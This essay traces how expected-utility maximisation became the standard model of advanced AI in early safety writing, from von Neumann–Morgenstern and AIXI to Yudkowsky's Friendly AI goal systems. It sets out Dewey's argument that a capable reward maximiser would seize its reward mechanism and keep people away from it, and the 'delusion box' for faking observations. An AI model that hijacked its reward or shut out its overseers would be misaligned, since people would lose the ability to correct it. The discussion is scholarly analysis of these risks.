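# How expected-utility maximisation became the default model of advanced AI in early safety writing

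## What it means to call an AI an expected-utility maximiser

Expected-utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, averages these numbers for each action according to how likely the outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists and philosophers developed the rule as an account of rational human choice. Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers on the risks of advanced AI adopted it as their usual description of such an AI. They described a single agent that had a utility function over the state of the whole world and chose whatever action had the highest expected utility.

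Little of the AI that existed then fit this description. Working systems in the 2000s were mostly narrow programs such as spam filters, speech recognisers and chess engines. A chess engine does maximise a score, but the score covers only positions on a board. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had followed the discussion for decades, later attributed this mismatch to how rudimentary AI was early on, which left people to extrapolate from ideas about human thinking (Drexler, 2018, a conference talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*). His report of the same title (Drexler, 2019) traced the "rational utility-directed agent" to an idealised model of human decision makers. How much that borrowing matters depends on what people mean when they call an AI an expected-utility maximiser, and they can mean quite different things.

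### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a way things could turn out, and a preference is a ranking of two options. For a machine, it is safest to treat a preference as a fact about behaviour. The philosopher Adam Bales does this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), where a system prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Almost any action in the real world is a lottery in this sense, because it has several possible results. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

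The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome with a utility of 60 and a gamble with a 70% chance of a utility of 100 and a 30% chance of a utility of 0. The certain outcome has an expected utility of 60, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble, despite the 30% chance of the worst outcome.

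An outcome's utility need not be proportional to its value in money. A person who takes £60 for certain over a 70% chance of £100 may still be maximising expected utility, because the last £40 may matter less to her than the first £60. If £0, £60 and £100 have utilities of 0, 80 and 100 for her, the certain £60 has an expected utility of 80 and the gamble has 70. Utility need not measure pleasure or self-interest either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners. A machine's utility function could likewise rank outcomes by human welfare, or by the number of chess games won.

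The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that lotteries could be used to measure utilities, such as the 60 in the example. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100, an outcome is worth 60 when the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 60% chance of the best outcome with a 40% chance of the worst. The agent in the example prefers the gamble because it values the sure thing the same as a 60% chance of the best outcome, and the gamble gives it a 70% chance.

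The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Replacing 0, 60 and 100 with 10, 16 and 20 would leave every choice the same. But the relative spacing of the values does affect choices. If the middle outcome is raised from 60 to 80, the order of the three outcomes does not change, but the agent now declines the gamble.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ramsey's method works only if the agent already judges lotteries by their averages. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer to why it should in 1944. They started from preferences alone and asked which patterns of preference among lotteries can be written as expected utility. Their theorem uses four conditions, or axioms. The illustrations below mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

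- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios. It is harder when one option is that two more people learn to read and the other is that two more people live to sixty.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A. A car buyer could break this by ranking B over A for speed and C over B for safety, then A over C for looks.
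- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people insist that they would never risk their life for $10. The same people would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, and so accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: if two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

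The French economist Maurice Allais gave a famous illustration of independence in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn, and people first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and many people switch to the gamble. By independence, this change should not affect their choice, because tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options each time.

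No utility function over money fits both choices. Taking the certain $2,400 in the first case implies that 0.34 U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 U($2,500) + 0.01 U($0). Taking the gamble in the second case implies that it is smaller. People who make both choices often see nothing wrong with them after hearing the conflict explained, which is why independence remains contested as a rule of rationality.

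The theorem itself is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some utility function $u$ such that, for any two lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{o} L(o)\,u(o) \ \ge\ \sum_{o} M(o)\,u(o)$$

where $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, and $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, like the odds in a casino, whereas Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 starts from preferences among acts with uncertain results and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from them.

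The utility function is derived from preferences that already have a certain structure, and it summarises them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, therefore concludes only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function.

### Explicit and as-if maximisers

Very different systems can choose as if they were maximising expected utility. An explicit maximiser stores a utility function and computes which action scores highest. For example, a program might store the utilities 0, 60 and 100, multiply them by probabilities and output the action with the highest total. An engineer could run this program on every problem it could ever meet, record the answers in an enormous table, and replace the program with the table. The table contains no utilities and does no arithmetic,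 but its choices are identical, so they can still be described as maximising the original function. This makes it an as-if maximiser, a system whose choices can be described as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it.

Bales works with the weaker, as-if claim, arguing that the difference is irrelevant to predicting what a system will do. That seems right, but the difference matters a lot to anyone designing or inspecting the system. An engineer can change the explicit program's goals by editing three numbers, but has to rewrite the table's rows to change its "goals". An inspector can read the utilities from the program's memory, but can only infer the table's "goals" from its choices, and Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

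Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose choices fit expected utility can also be described as a person whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility. Both descriptions match the choices, so the choices alone cannot show which one is true.

A recent as-if claim concerns language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a 2025 finding that, as these models become more capable, their values conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory, so that "they can be described as maximizing a utility function". The finding concerns patterns in the models' preferences and does not imply that anyone could find such a function inside a model. The 2026 paper also gives the pattern little weight, because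 it regards the models' training as itself built on the axioms of rational choice.

As-if claims can also be far too easy to satisfy. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades seem to violate transitivity, but a utility function can fit them all if "an apple at time 1" and "an apple at time 3" count as different outcomes. Likewise, a utility function can fit the Allais choices if "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" count as different outcomes. Any behaviour at all maximises expected utility if we assign positive utility to whatever the system actually does and zero to everything else.

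So an as-if claim is informative only if the allowed utility functions are limited, and that limit is hard to specify. One natural proposal is to allow only functions of the state of the world. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, objected that this would exclude human values because they concern whole histories. The commenter's example was that people would prevent suffering in the past if they could.

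### A standard, a prediction or a model

Even when the kind of maximiser is specified, the sentence "an advanced AI is an expected-utility maximiser" can mean three things. It can be a standard that says a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility, a prediction that advanced AI systems will do so, or a simplifying model that is useful for working out what such a system might do even though no real system fits it exactly.

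Psychologists have documented at length that expected-utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations. These failures do not settle whether people ought to follow the theory. Economists kept using it as a model because it was tractable and often accurate enough.

These readings are easy to confuse. LessWrong's *Expected utility*, an encyclopedia entry on the website where much of the early discussion took place, begins with what a rational decision maker will do. It then credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that "a rational agent ought to have preferences that maximize his total utility". Their theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. It doesn't show that an agent will or ought to have such preferences. The "ought" requires the further assumption that rationality demands the axioms,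 which the Allais choices and the doubts about completeness call into question.

Predicting that AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers requires a reason to think that the processes that produce them will yield systems that satisfy the axioms. The prediction must also specify a date or a level of ability. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the hypothesis that the first AI with general abilities will behave like a maximiser from the hypothesis that systems will come closer to the ideal as they move well beyond human level. One could accept the second and doubt the first. Whether the theorems can support either hypothesis is disputed, but a machine with finite computing power cannot maximise exactly in any case. With ten possible actions at each step, there are already 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, before accounting for uncertainty about the world. The serious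 form of the prediction is therefore that advanced systems will approximate maximisers, and what this implies about their behaviour depends heavily on how close the approximation is.

Using expected-utility maximisation only as a model is a weaker commitment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agent maximises expected utility and studies what the agent would do when facing a tree of successive choices. Finding an AI that violates the independence axiom would not refute such a paper. A better test is whether its conclusions still hold when the assumption is relaxed, and whether another model would have given different ones. Levine presents the utility maximiser alongside a model from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution over what it will observe, and the agent acts to make those observations come true. Bales recommends using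 several models together, including expected utility, and treating each as partial evidence.

### The main writers and their texts

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He published the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. "Friendly AI" was his term for an advanced AI designed to have benevolent goals and to keep them as it improves itself. He published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004 and a widely cited chapter on AI as a global risk in 2008.

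The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* in 2007 and *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, published a paper on Omohundro's drives in 2010. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, co-wrote two overview papers published in 2012, one with Louie Helm and one with Anna Salamon.

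The other centre was Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Bostrom published a short paper on the ethics of advanced AI in 2003, *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012 and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. His colleague Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, wrote a 2012 study of question-answering AI with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Armstrong then published a paper on how intelligence relates to goals in 2013 and the short book *Smarter Than Us* in 2014.

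## The rational agent that safety writers inherited from economics and AI research

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom inherited a formal picture of an ideal agent. By 2001 economists had worked with expected utility for more than half a century, and the leading AI textbook presented its subject as the design of rational agents. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had also written an equation for an agent that could learn to act well in any computable world. Two other computer scientists, David Parkes and Michael Wellman, made the link to economics explicit in 2015, when they wrote that AI researchers aim to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory (quoted in Naudé 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*).

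A safety writer could agree with an earlier author without having drawn on that author's work, so it matters who cited whom, and for what.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computers and was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

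Good knew the decision theory well. He had published "Rational Decisions" in 1952, and in the 1965 paper he mentions a "principle of rationality" that recommends maximising expected utility. In a passage on perception, he says that someone who hears a garbled word should work out how probable each candidate word is, then take the utilities into account when choosing between them. He immediately adds that the expected cost of handling information, including the cost of theorising, has to count as well. He also held that probabilities are only partially ordered, which means that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. An agent whose choice depends on such a pair may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

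Good expected the machine to be a large artificial neural network that an instructor would teach like a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. A synapse that had contributed successfully would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and an idle one would have a small chance of weakening. This reinforcement would change the machine without requiring it to calculate how much reinforcement it would get. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already responded to the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. Part of his answer was that homing missiles behave "as if they were motivated". This is a much weaker as-if claim than the claim that a machine's choices fit a utility function.

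The safety writers cited Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, credits him with describing both the explosion and the need for human-friendly goals in 1959. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list four of his papers, from 1959 to 1982, among earlier discussions of the subject. These citations are not evidence that the safety writers took the expected-utility maximiser from him.

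### The rational agent in the standard textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, became the most widely used textbook in the field. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A rational agent takes the action that can be expected to score highest on its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and any knowledge its designer built in.

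The designer chooses the performance measure and can choose badly. If a cleaning robot's measure is the amount of dirt it sucks up, the robot can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and sucking it up again.

The book then describes four basic designs, in order of sophistication:

- A simple reflex agent responds to what it currently perceives by fixed rules.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of parts of the world it cannot currently see.
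- A goal-based agent looks for actions that will lead to a goal.
- A utility-based agent has a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The utility-based agent comes last because a goal only separates success from failure. Many routes will get a taxi to its destination, and a utility function can rank them by speed, safety and cost. It can also settle conflicts between goals, or weigh a valuable goal that the agent may not reach against a lesser one that it almost certainly will. A designer can add learning to any of the four agents.

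An agent can be rational by Russell and Norvig's definition without being an explicit maximiser, though a reader of their textbook could easily conclude that rational agents are utility-based agents. Suppose a robot lives in a world of two squares and earns a point for each clean square at each moment, with no penalty for moving. The rule "clean if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one" is rational, because no other behaviour can be expected to score higher. A robot that follows this rule is a simple reflex agent and has no utility function.

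In 2012 Omohundro wrote that rational economic behaviour had become the foundation of modern AI, and he referred readers to Russell and Norvig's textbook for an account of it. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had also influenced the textbook, whose third edition, in 2009, discussed their warnings about AI. The textbook offered Omohundro a standard for designers to aim at, but defining that standard could not settle whether engineers would reach it, or would build utility-based agents to do so.

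### AIXI and the intelligence of an agent

A utility-based agent needs some idea of what its actions will lead to, but Hutter wanted an agent that could start without this knowledge. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he argued that nearly every known facet of intelligence can be formulated as "maximizing some utility function", and presented AIXI, a model that maximises utility in an unknown environment.

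The agent runs for a fixed number of cycles, $m$. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its utility is the sum of its rewards. If the agent knew the true probabilities of everything that could happen, it could choose well using standard decision theory, for which Hutter cites von Neumann and Morgenstern. He says there is "nothing remarkable" in that part of the paper.

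AIXI does not know the probabilities, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict what has happened so far and weights the rest by simplicity, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had devised this weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences of data. Finally, AIXI works backwards from the last cycle to find the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action in every later cycle. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

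$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to those actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The square bracket contains the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best response to it.

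Suppose, to simplify, that only two programs fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true, action B earns 10 if the longer one is true, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are about 0.89 for A and 1.11 for B, so AIXI takes B, although it assigns the shorter program eight times the probability. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, AIXI drops it and puts all the weight on the longer one.

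Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can work out the weights exactly. Hutter also described a restricted version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and allows each a time $t$ per cycle. This version's computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, about as long as a 125-character message, $2^l$ is around 10³⁰¹.

Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments for regarding AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015 he and Jan Leike helped weaken those arguments by showing that an unlucky choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. The length of a program depends on the language, and a language can be chosen so that the simplest worlds are ones where any departure from the policy permanently ends all reward. AIXI then never departs from the policy, so it never learns whether doing so would actually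 end the reward.

Naudé argues that expected utility in general confines AI to "small worlds", narrow settings in which concerns about misaligned goals "may lose urgency". AIXI is a counterexample in theory, since it covers every computable environment. But it needs infinite computation to do so, so it is not evidence that a real machine could do the same.

AIXI clearly influenced the safety writers. Omohundro cited Hutter's 2005 book alongside the textbook. In his history of AI in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an ideal agent of this kind, referred to Hutter's work, and presented AI research as a search for practical shortcuts to the ideal. LessWrong's entry on AIXI uses expected utility as a model rather than a prediction, saying that AIXI "does not serve as a design for a real-world AI" but is valuable as a theoretical illustration.

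In 2007 Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg turned the same framework into a measure of intelligence. Their informal version, which they distilled from dozens of existing definitions, was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving, $E$ is the set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. An agent's intelligence is its average success, with simple environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

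Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the informal definition in 2012, so safety writers did draw on it. The definition makes one of their claims look easier to establish than it is. If intelligence means success at collecting reward, a more intelligent agent is a better reward collector by definition. But the formula scores only behaviour, so a lookup table with the right entries would score as highly as an explicit maximiser. A high score also doesn't show that the system would pursue any particular goal once nobody was supplying a reward.

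### Self-modification that waits for a proof

AIXI cannot change its own program, because in Hutter's formalism the agent and its environment are separate machines, and neither can access the other's working memory. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed a design that could rewrite all of its own code. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

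The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a utility function (typically expected future reward), and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the environment. Alongside the problem solver runs a second program that searches systematically for proofs. It looks for one kind of theorem in particular:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching})$$

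When the machine finds a proof of this for some new program, it switches to that program. The rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance that further searching will find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could call each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine also evaluates every change with the utility function it already has. But it does not make any improvement, however large, whose benefit it cannot prove.

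Logic makes this harder than it might seem. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine handing over to a successor that uses the same logic will therefore struggle to show in general that the successor's proofs are reliable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this obstacle in 2013. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at Yudkowsky's institute, continued the work in 2014 and discussed Schmidhuber's machine. By then Yudkowsky had been writing for more than a decade about AIs that keep their goals through self-improvement. His *Creating Friendly AI* appeared two years before Schmidhuber's proposal, so he cannot have taken the idea from that proposal.

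### From reward to utility

Hutter's agent maximises a numerical reward that it receives from outside. He explained that humans would eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Daniel Dewey argued in a short 2011 conference paper, *Learning What to Value*, that a powerful agent would not leave humans in a position to dictate this.

His argument starts from the fact that a real agent is a physical object, and so is whatever delivers its reward, such as a sensor, a wire or a person with a button. The agent chooses the actions that lead to the most expected reward. Once it is capable enough, it can take control of the delivery mechanism and set the reward to its maximum. Doing the task its designers intended can at best earn the same amount, and leaves them free to withhold it. So the agent seizes the mechanism and keeps people away from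 it. A cleverer reward scheme does not help, because the agent aims for the reward itself, whatever the designers meant it to represent.

Dewey's remedy was a small change to Hutter's equation. He replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history:

$$r_1+\cdots+r_m \quad\longrightarrow\quad U(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)$$

A designer can make this function depend on what the history implies about the state of the world. A cleaning robot might then assign high utility to histories that are good evidence of a clean room. Covering its camera would hide any mess from the robot, but the history would include that act, and a well-made function would score that history low. The agent also has no reason to hijack a reward channel, because its utility calculation doesn't use a reward.

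An agent with a badly designed utility function could still be deceived. At the same conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that several standard kinds of agent would use it.

Writing down a utility function for everything people care about seemed hopeless, so Dewey also proposed giving the agent a range of candidate functions and having it learn from evidence which is right. Meanwhile, the agent averages the candidates' scores, weighted by probability. If it gives a 70% probability to a function that scores a plan at 10, and 30% to one that scores it at −40, the plan is worth 7 − 12 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing, at 0.

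Safety writers usually had in mind an agent whose utility function concerns the world rather than a reward signal. This model can be traced to Hutter's formalism, which Dewey openly modified. Bostrom then set out Dewey's version in *Superintelligence*.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the first premise in a 2022 post titled *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI maximises reward by definition. When a neural network is trained, however, reward strengthens some tendencies and weakens others, much as in Good's 1965 sketch. The finished network may pursue reward, something that accompanied reward in training, or no definite goal. Turner's objection doesn't affect Dewey's reasoning about agents that do maximise expected reward, but Dewey assumed in 2011 that training would produce such agents. Whether a given training process does so is an empirical question.

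### Agents with limited computing power

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who later helped found AI, proposed in 1955 that economists replace the perfectly rational agent with an organism of "limited knowledge and ability", a phrase Naudé quotes. One of his examples was a person selling a house. An expected-utility maximiser would estimate the probability of every possible offer and calculate the best moment to accept. Simon's seller sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, raising the price if good offers come easily and lowering it if none come.

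Such a seller needs only a line between good enough and not good enough, rather than probabilities and a utility for every outcome. Simon later called this way of choosing "satisficing". He also allowed for payoffs with several components that the agent cannot trade off against one another, so its preferences may be incomplete. Safety writers later discussed satisficing as a way to restrain an AI, whereas Simon argued that an agent with limited powers often has no better way to choose.

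Russell, the co-author of the textbook, kept maximisation but moved it. In work with Eric Wefald and then Devika Subramanian in the early 1990s, he applied it to the choice of a program and not to each choice of action. Given a machine $M$, an environment $E$ and a utility function $U$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, E, U)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running one of them. Time spent thinking counts, because the world moves on while the program runs. Russell and Subramanian's illustration was a machine that sorts mail. A slow, careful method of reading postcodes makes fewer mistakes, but is useless if the next letter arrives before it has finished. Since finding the very best program is usually too hard, they also defined a looser target: a program that would do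 at least as well as the best one if it ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

Under bounded optimality, the designer still judges programs by expected utility, but the best program could be a set of reflexes, or a mixture of habits and occasional planning. Russell and Norvig discussed bounded optimality in the closing chapter of their textbook and favoured it over perfect rationality as a goal for AI. Every safety writer who cited the book could therefore have read about it there, though that does not prove that any of them used the idea.

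Some safety writers allowed for limited resources. Armstrong, in his work on how intelligence relates to goals, suggested that "intelligence" meant the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources, citing the AI researcher Pei Wang. In 2012, Omohundro defined a class of systems by a formula very close to Russell's, in which an ideally rational designer picks the best program that a limited machine can run. The resemblance alone does not establish that he got it from Russell. He reasoned that with almost no computing power, the best program repeats a single action. As computing power grows, the best program becomes a set of reflexes, then a learner, then a planner, then a system that redesigns itself, and with enough resources it maximises expected utility exactly.

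How much that last stage matters depends on how far away it is. Omohundro estimates that the straightforward calculation takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps for an agent with $S$ possible sensations, $A$ possible actions and a life of $N$ moments. With two sensations, two actions and a hundred moments, that is about 10⁶² steps. According to Russell, the best real systems may keep using shortcuts that look nothing like the equation they approximate.

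## From supergoals to utility functions in Yudkowsky's Friendly AI writing

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described an AI's motives as a network of goals in which one top goal gives all the others their value. By 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about AIs with utility functions, and by 2008 he described a powerful AI as a process that steers the future toward outcomes its utility function favours. He argued at length for the network, mostly from engineering and evolutionary psychology, but much less for the switch to the language of utility functions.

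### The goal network

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a goal is a thermostat, which turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers a room towards 73. A mind pursues goals in a fuller sense. It pictures the world as it is and the world as it wants it to be, and picks actions it predicts will lead from one to the other. Yudkowsky asserted that any real-world AI would work this way.

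A supergoal is a goal that the AI values for its own sake. A subgoal is desirable only because the AI predicts it will lead to something else desirable. For example, someone opens a car door to get into the car, and gets into the car to drive to work. Getting into the car is therefore the "parent goal" of opening the door and a "child goal" of driving to work.

Desirability passes backwards along these links, from ends to means. In one of Yudkowsky's diagrams, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94, so the AI does A, for a gain of 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E becomes a child goal worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one of A's consequences loses value and the desirability of doing A drops to 19, the gain falls to 10.06 and the value of E automatically falls to 8.35.

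He applied this to an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI wants at least 512 GB of memory to model traffic so that it can reduce congestion. It reduces congestion because people want to arrive on time, and helping them do so is part of being Friendly, as long as this doesn't come at others' expense. Suppose a punctual city is worth 100 to the AI, a good traffic model raises the chance of one by 40 percentage points, and the memory raises the chance of a good model by 50 percentage points. The memory is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. If engineers find a way to model traffic just as well with half the memory, the other half becomes worthless to the AI.

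If the designers cut the chain short and make smooth traffic a supergoal, the AI might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. Yudkowsky stressed that such an AI need not be a fanatic, only an ordinary traffic controller to which it had never occurred that running over pedestrians was bad. Suppose driving through a crowded crossing improves traffic by 5 units and does 1,000 units of harm. An AI that values only traffic scores this plan at +5, while an AI with the whole chain scores it at −995.

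### Expected utility under another name

Subgoals were a way to save computation. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with enough computing power could do without them and make each decision by "a separate prediction of expected supergoal fulfillment for each possible action".

This is the expected-utility rule, with the fulfilment of supergoals in place of utility. Yudkowsky presented it as an ideal that a goal system should see itself as approximating.

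However, Yudkowsky does not use the phrase "expected utility" in his chapters on goal systems and anthropomorphism, or in the opening of the design chapter, where he defends the structure. He writes instead of "desirability" and "expected payoff", and uses "utility" only loosely, as when he asks about the utility of punching someone back. He cites no decision theorist in these passages.

His most detailed example shows how close he was to the standard theory. An AI has the goal of causing a loud noise. It has observed a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone and found that flashes come before bangs, and it can make a flash by lighting up a monitor. It assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, and if they do, a flash leads to a noise 95% of the time. If the noise is worth 100, flashing the monitor has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, plus 0.19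 for the small chance that real lightning will strike anyway. Subtracting 1 for making the flash and 0.95 for the expected value of doing nothing leaves a net advantage of 74.24 for flashing.

The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the hypothesis drops from 80% to about 17%, and the advantage of flashing again drops to about 15. After the AI flashes again and hears nothing, the probability is about 1%, the advantage is slightly negative, and the AI stops. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a machine can give up on a failing plan without built-in frustration.

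He also believed that an AI could judge each attempt on its own, because considering later attempts would never change the decision. He wrote that he could not be bothered to prove this, and it is false if the AI can reuse a successful method. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of working, costs 2 to try, and yields 100 with each success. A single attempt has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 − 2 = −1. But if the method works, the AI can repeat it a hundred times at a profit of 98 each, which makes the first attempt worthwhile. Decision theorists had long called this the value of information.

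The 2001 design also differed from an agent with a fixed utility function because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as uncertain. It could then accept that a later version of itself might have better ones. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. Dewey's 2011 proposal, in which an agent learns which of many utility functions is correct, has a similar purpose.

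### Why every goal had to depend on Friendliness

One alternative that Yudkowsky compared with his network was an AI that chose whichever option came first in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could modify itself, it would soon destroy its own mind. He said he would still happily accept such a system if it turned out to be reliably Friendly.

The other alternative was an AI in which desirability spreads by association. After the thunderstorm, this AI would come to value flashes because they had occurred together with noise, and it would keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. An AI that follows predicted causes would stop, and Yudkowsky argued that this made it more intelligent as well as safer. He claimed, as a challenge, that a well-designed system of his kind would never run more than 1% slower than an associative one.

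The alphabetical and associative systems are weak competitors. Simon's house seller, who takes the first offer above an acceptable price, also predicts consequences and doesn't behave erratically. The comparison therefore shows that an AI should act on its predictions of what will happen, but not that it should always take the action with the highest expected score.

Yudkowsky's most practical argument for keeping Friendliness as the only supergoal concerned self-improvement. The programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its effort on improving itself rather than on helping the people nearby. They would want this because a more capable AI could do more good, and Yudkowsky advised them to have the AI value self-improvement for the same reason, rather than make it a second supergoal with more weight than Friendliness. The AI would then stop valuing any improvement that no longer served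 Friendliness. With two supergoals, it would still value that improvement, and Friendliness would have to outweigh it every time.

Some people worried that an AI built like this would be too calculating to be curious. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers could truthfully tell it that exploration rarely succeeds but is sometimes enormously valuable. He calculated that if the AI started out 98% confident that one exploration in a thousand leads to a great discovery, it would have to fail 1,694 times in a row before its confidence fell to 90%, and 6,086 times before it fell to 10%. It could therefore be as persistent as a curious person without valuing exploration for its own sake.

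But a mature AI could rewrite its own code, so it might turn a useful subgoal into a permanent drive. Yudkowsky answered this worry with the example of an AI that has learned that retaliating against attackers serves its goals. It could save perhaps a millisecond by replacing its reasoning about when to retaliate with an instinct. The instinct would also make it retaliate when doing so is harmful, judged by the supergoals it has when deciding whether to make the change. That harm would far outweigh the time saved, so the AI would almost certainly keep the reasoning.

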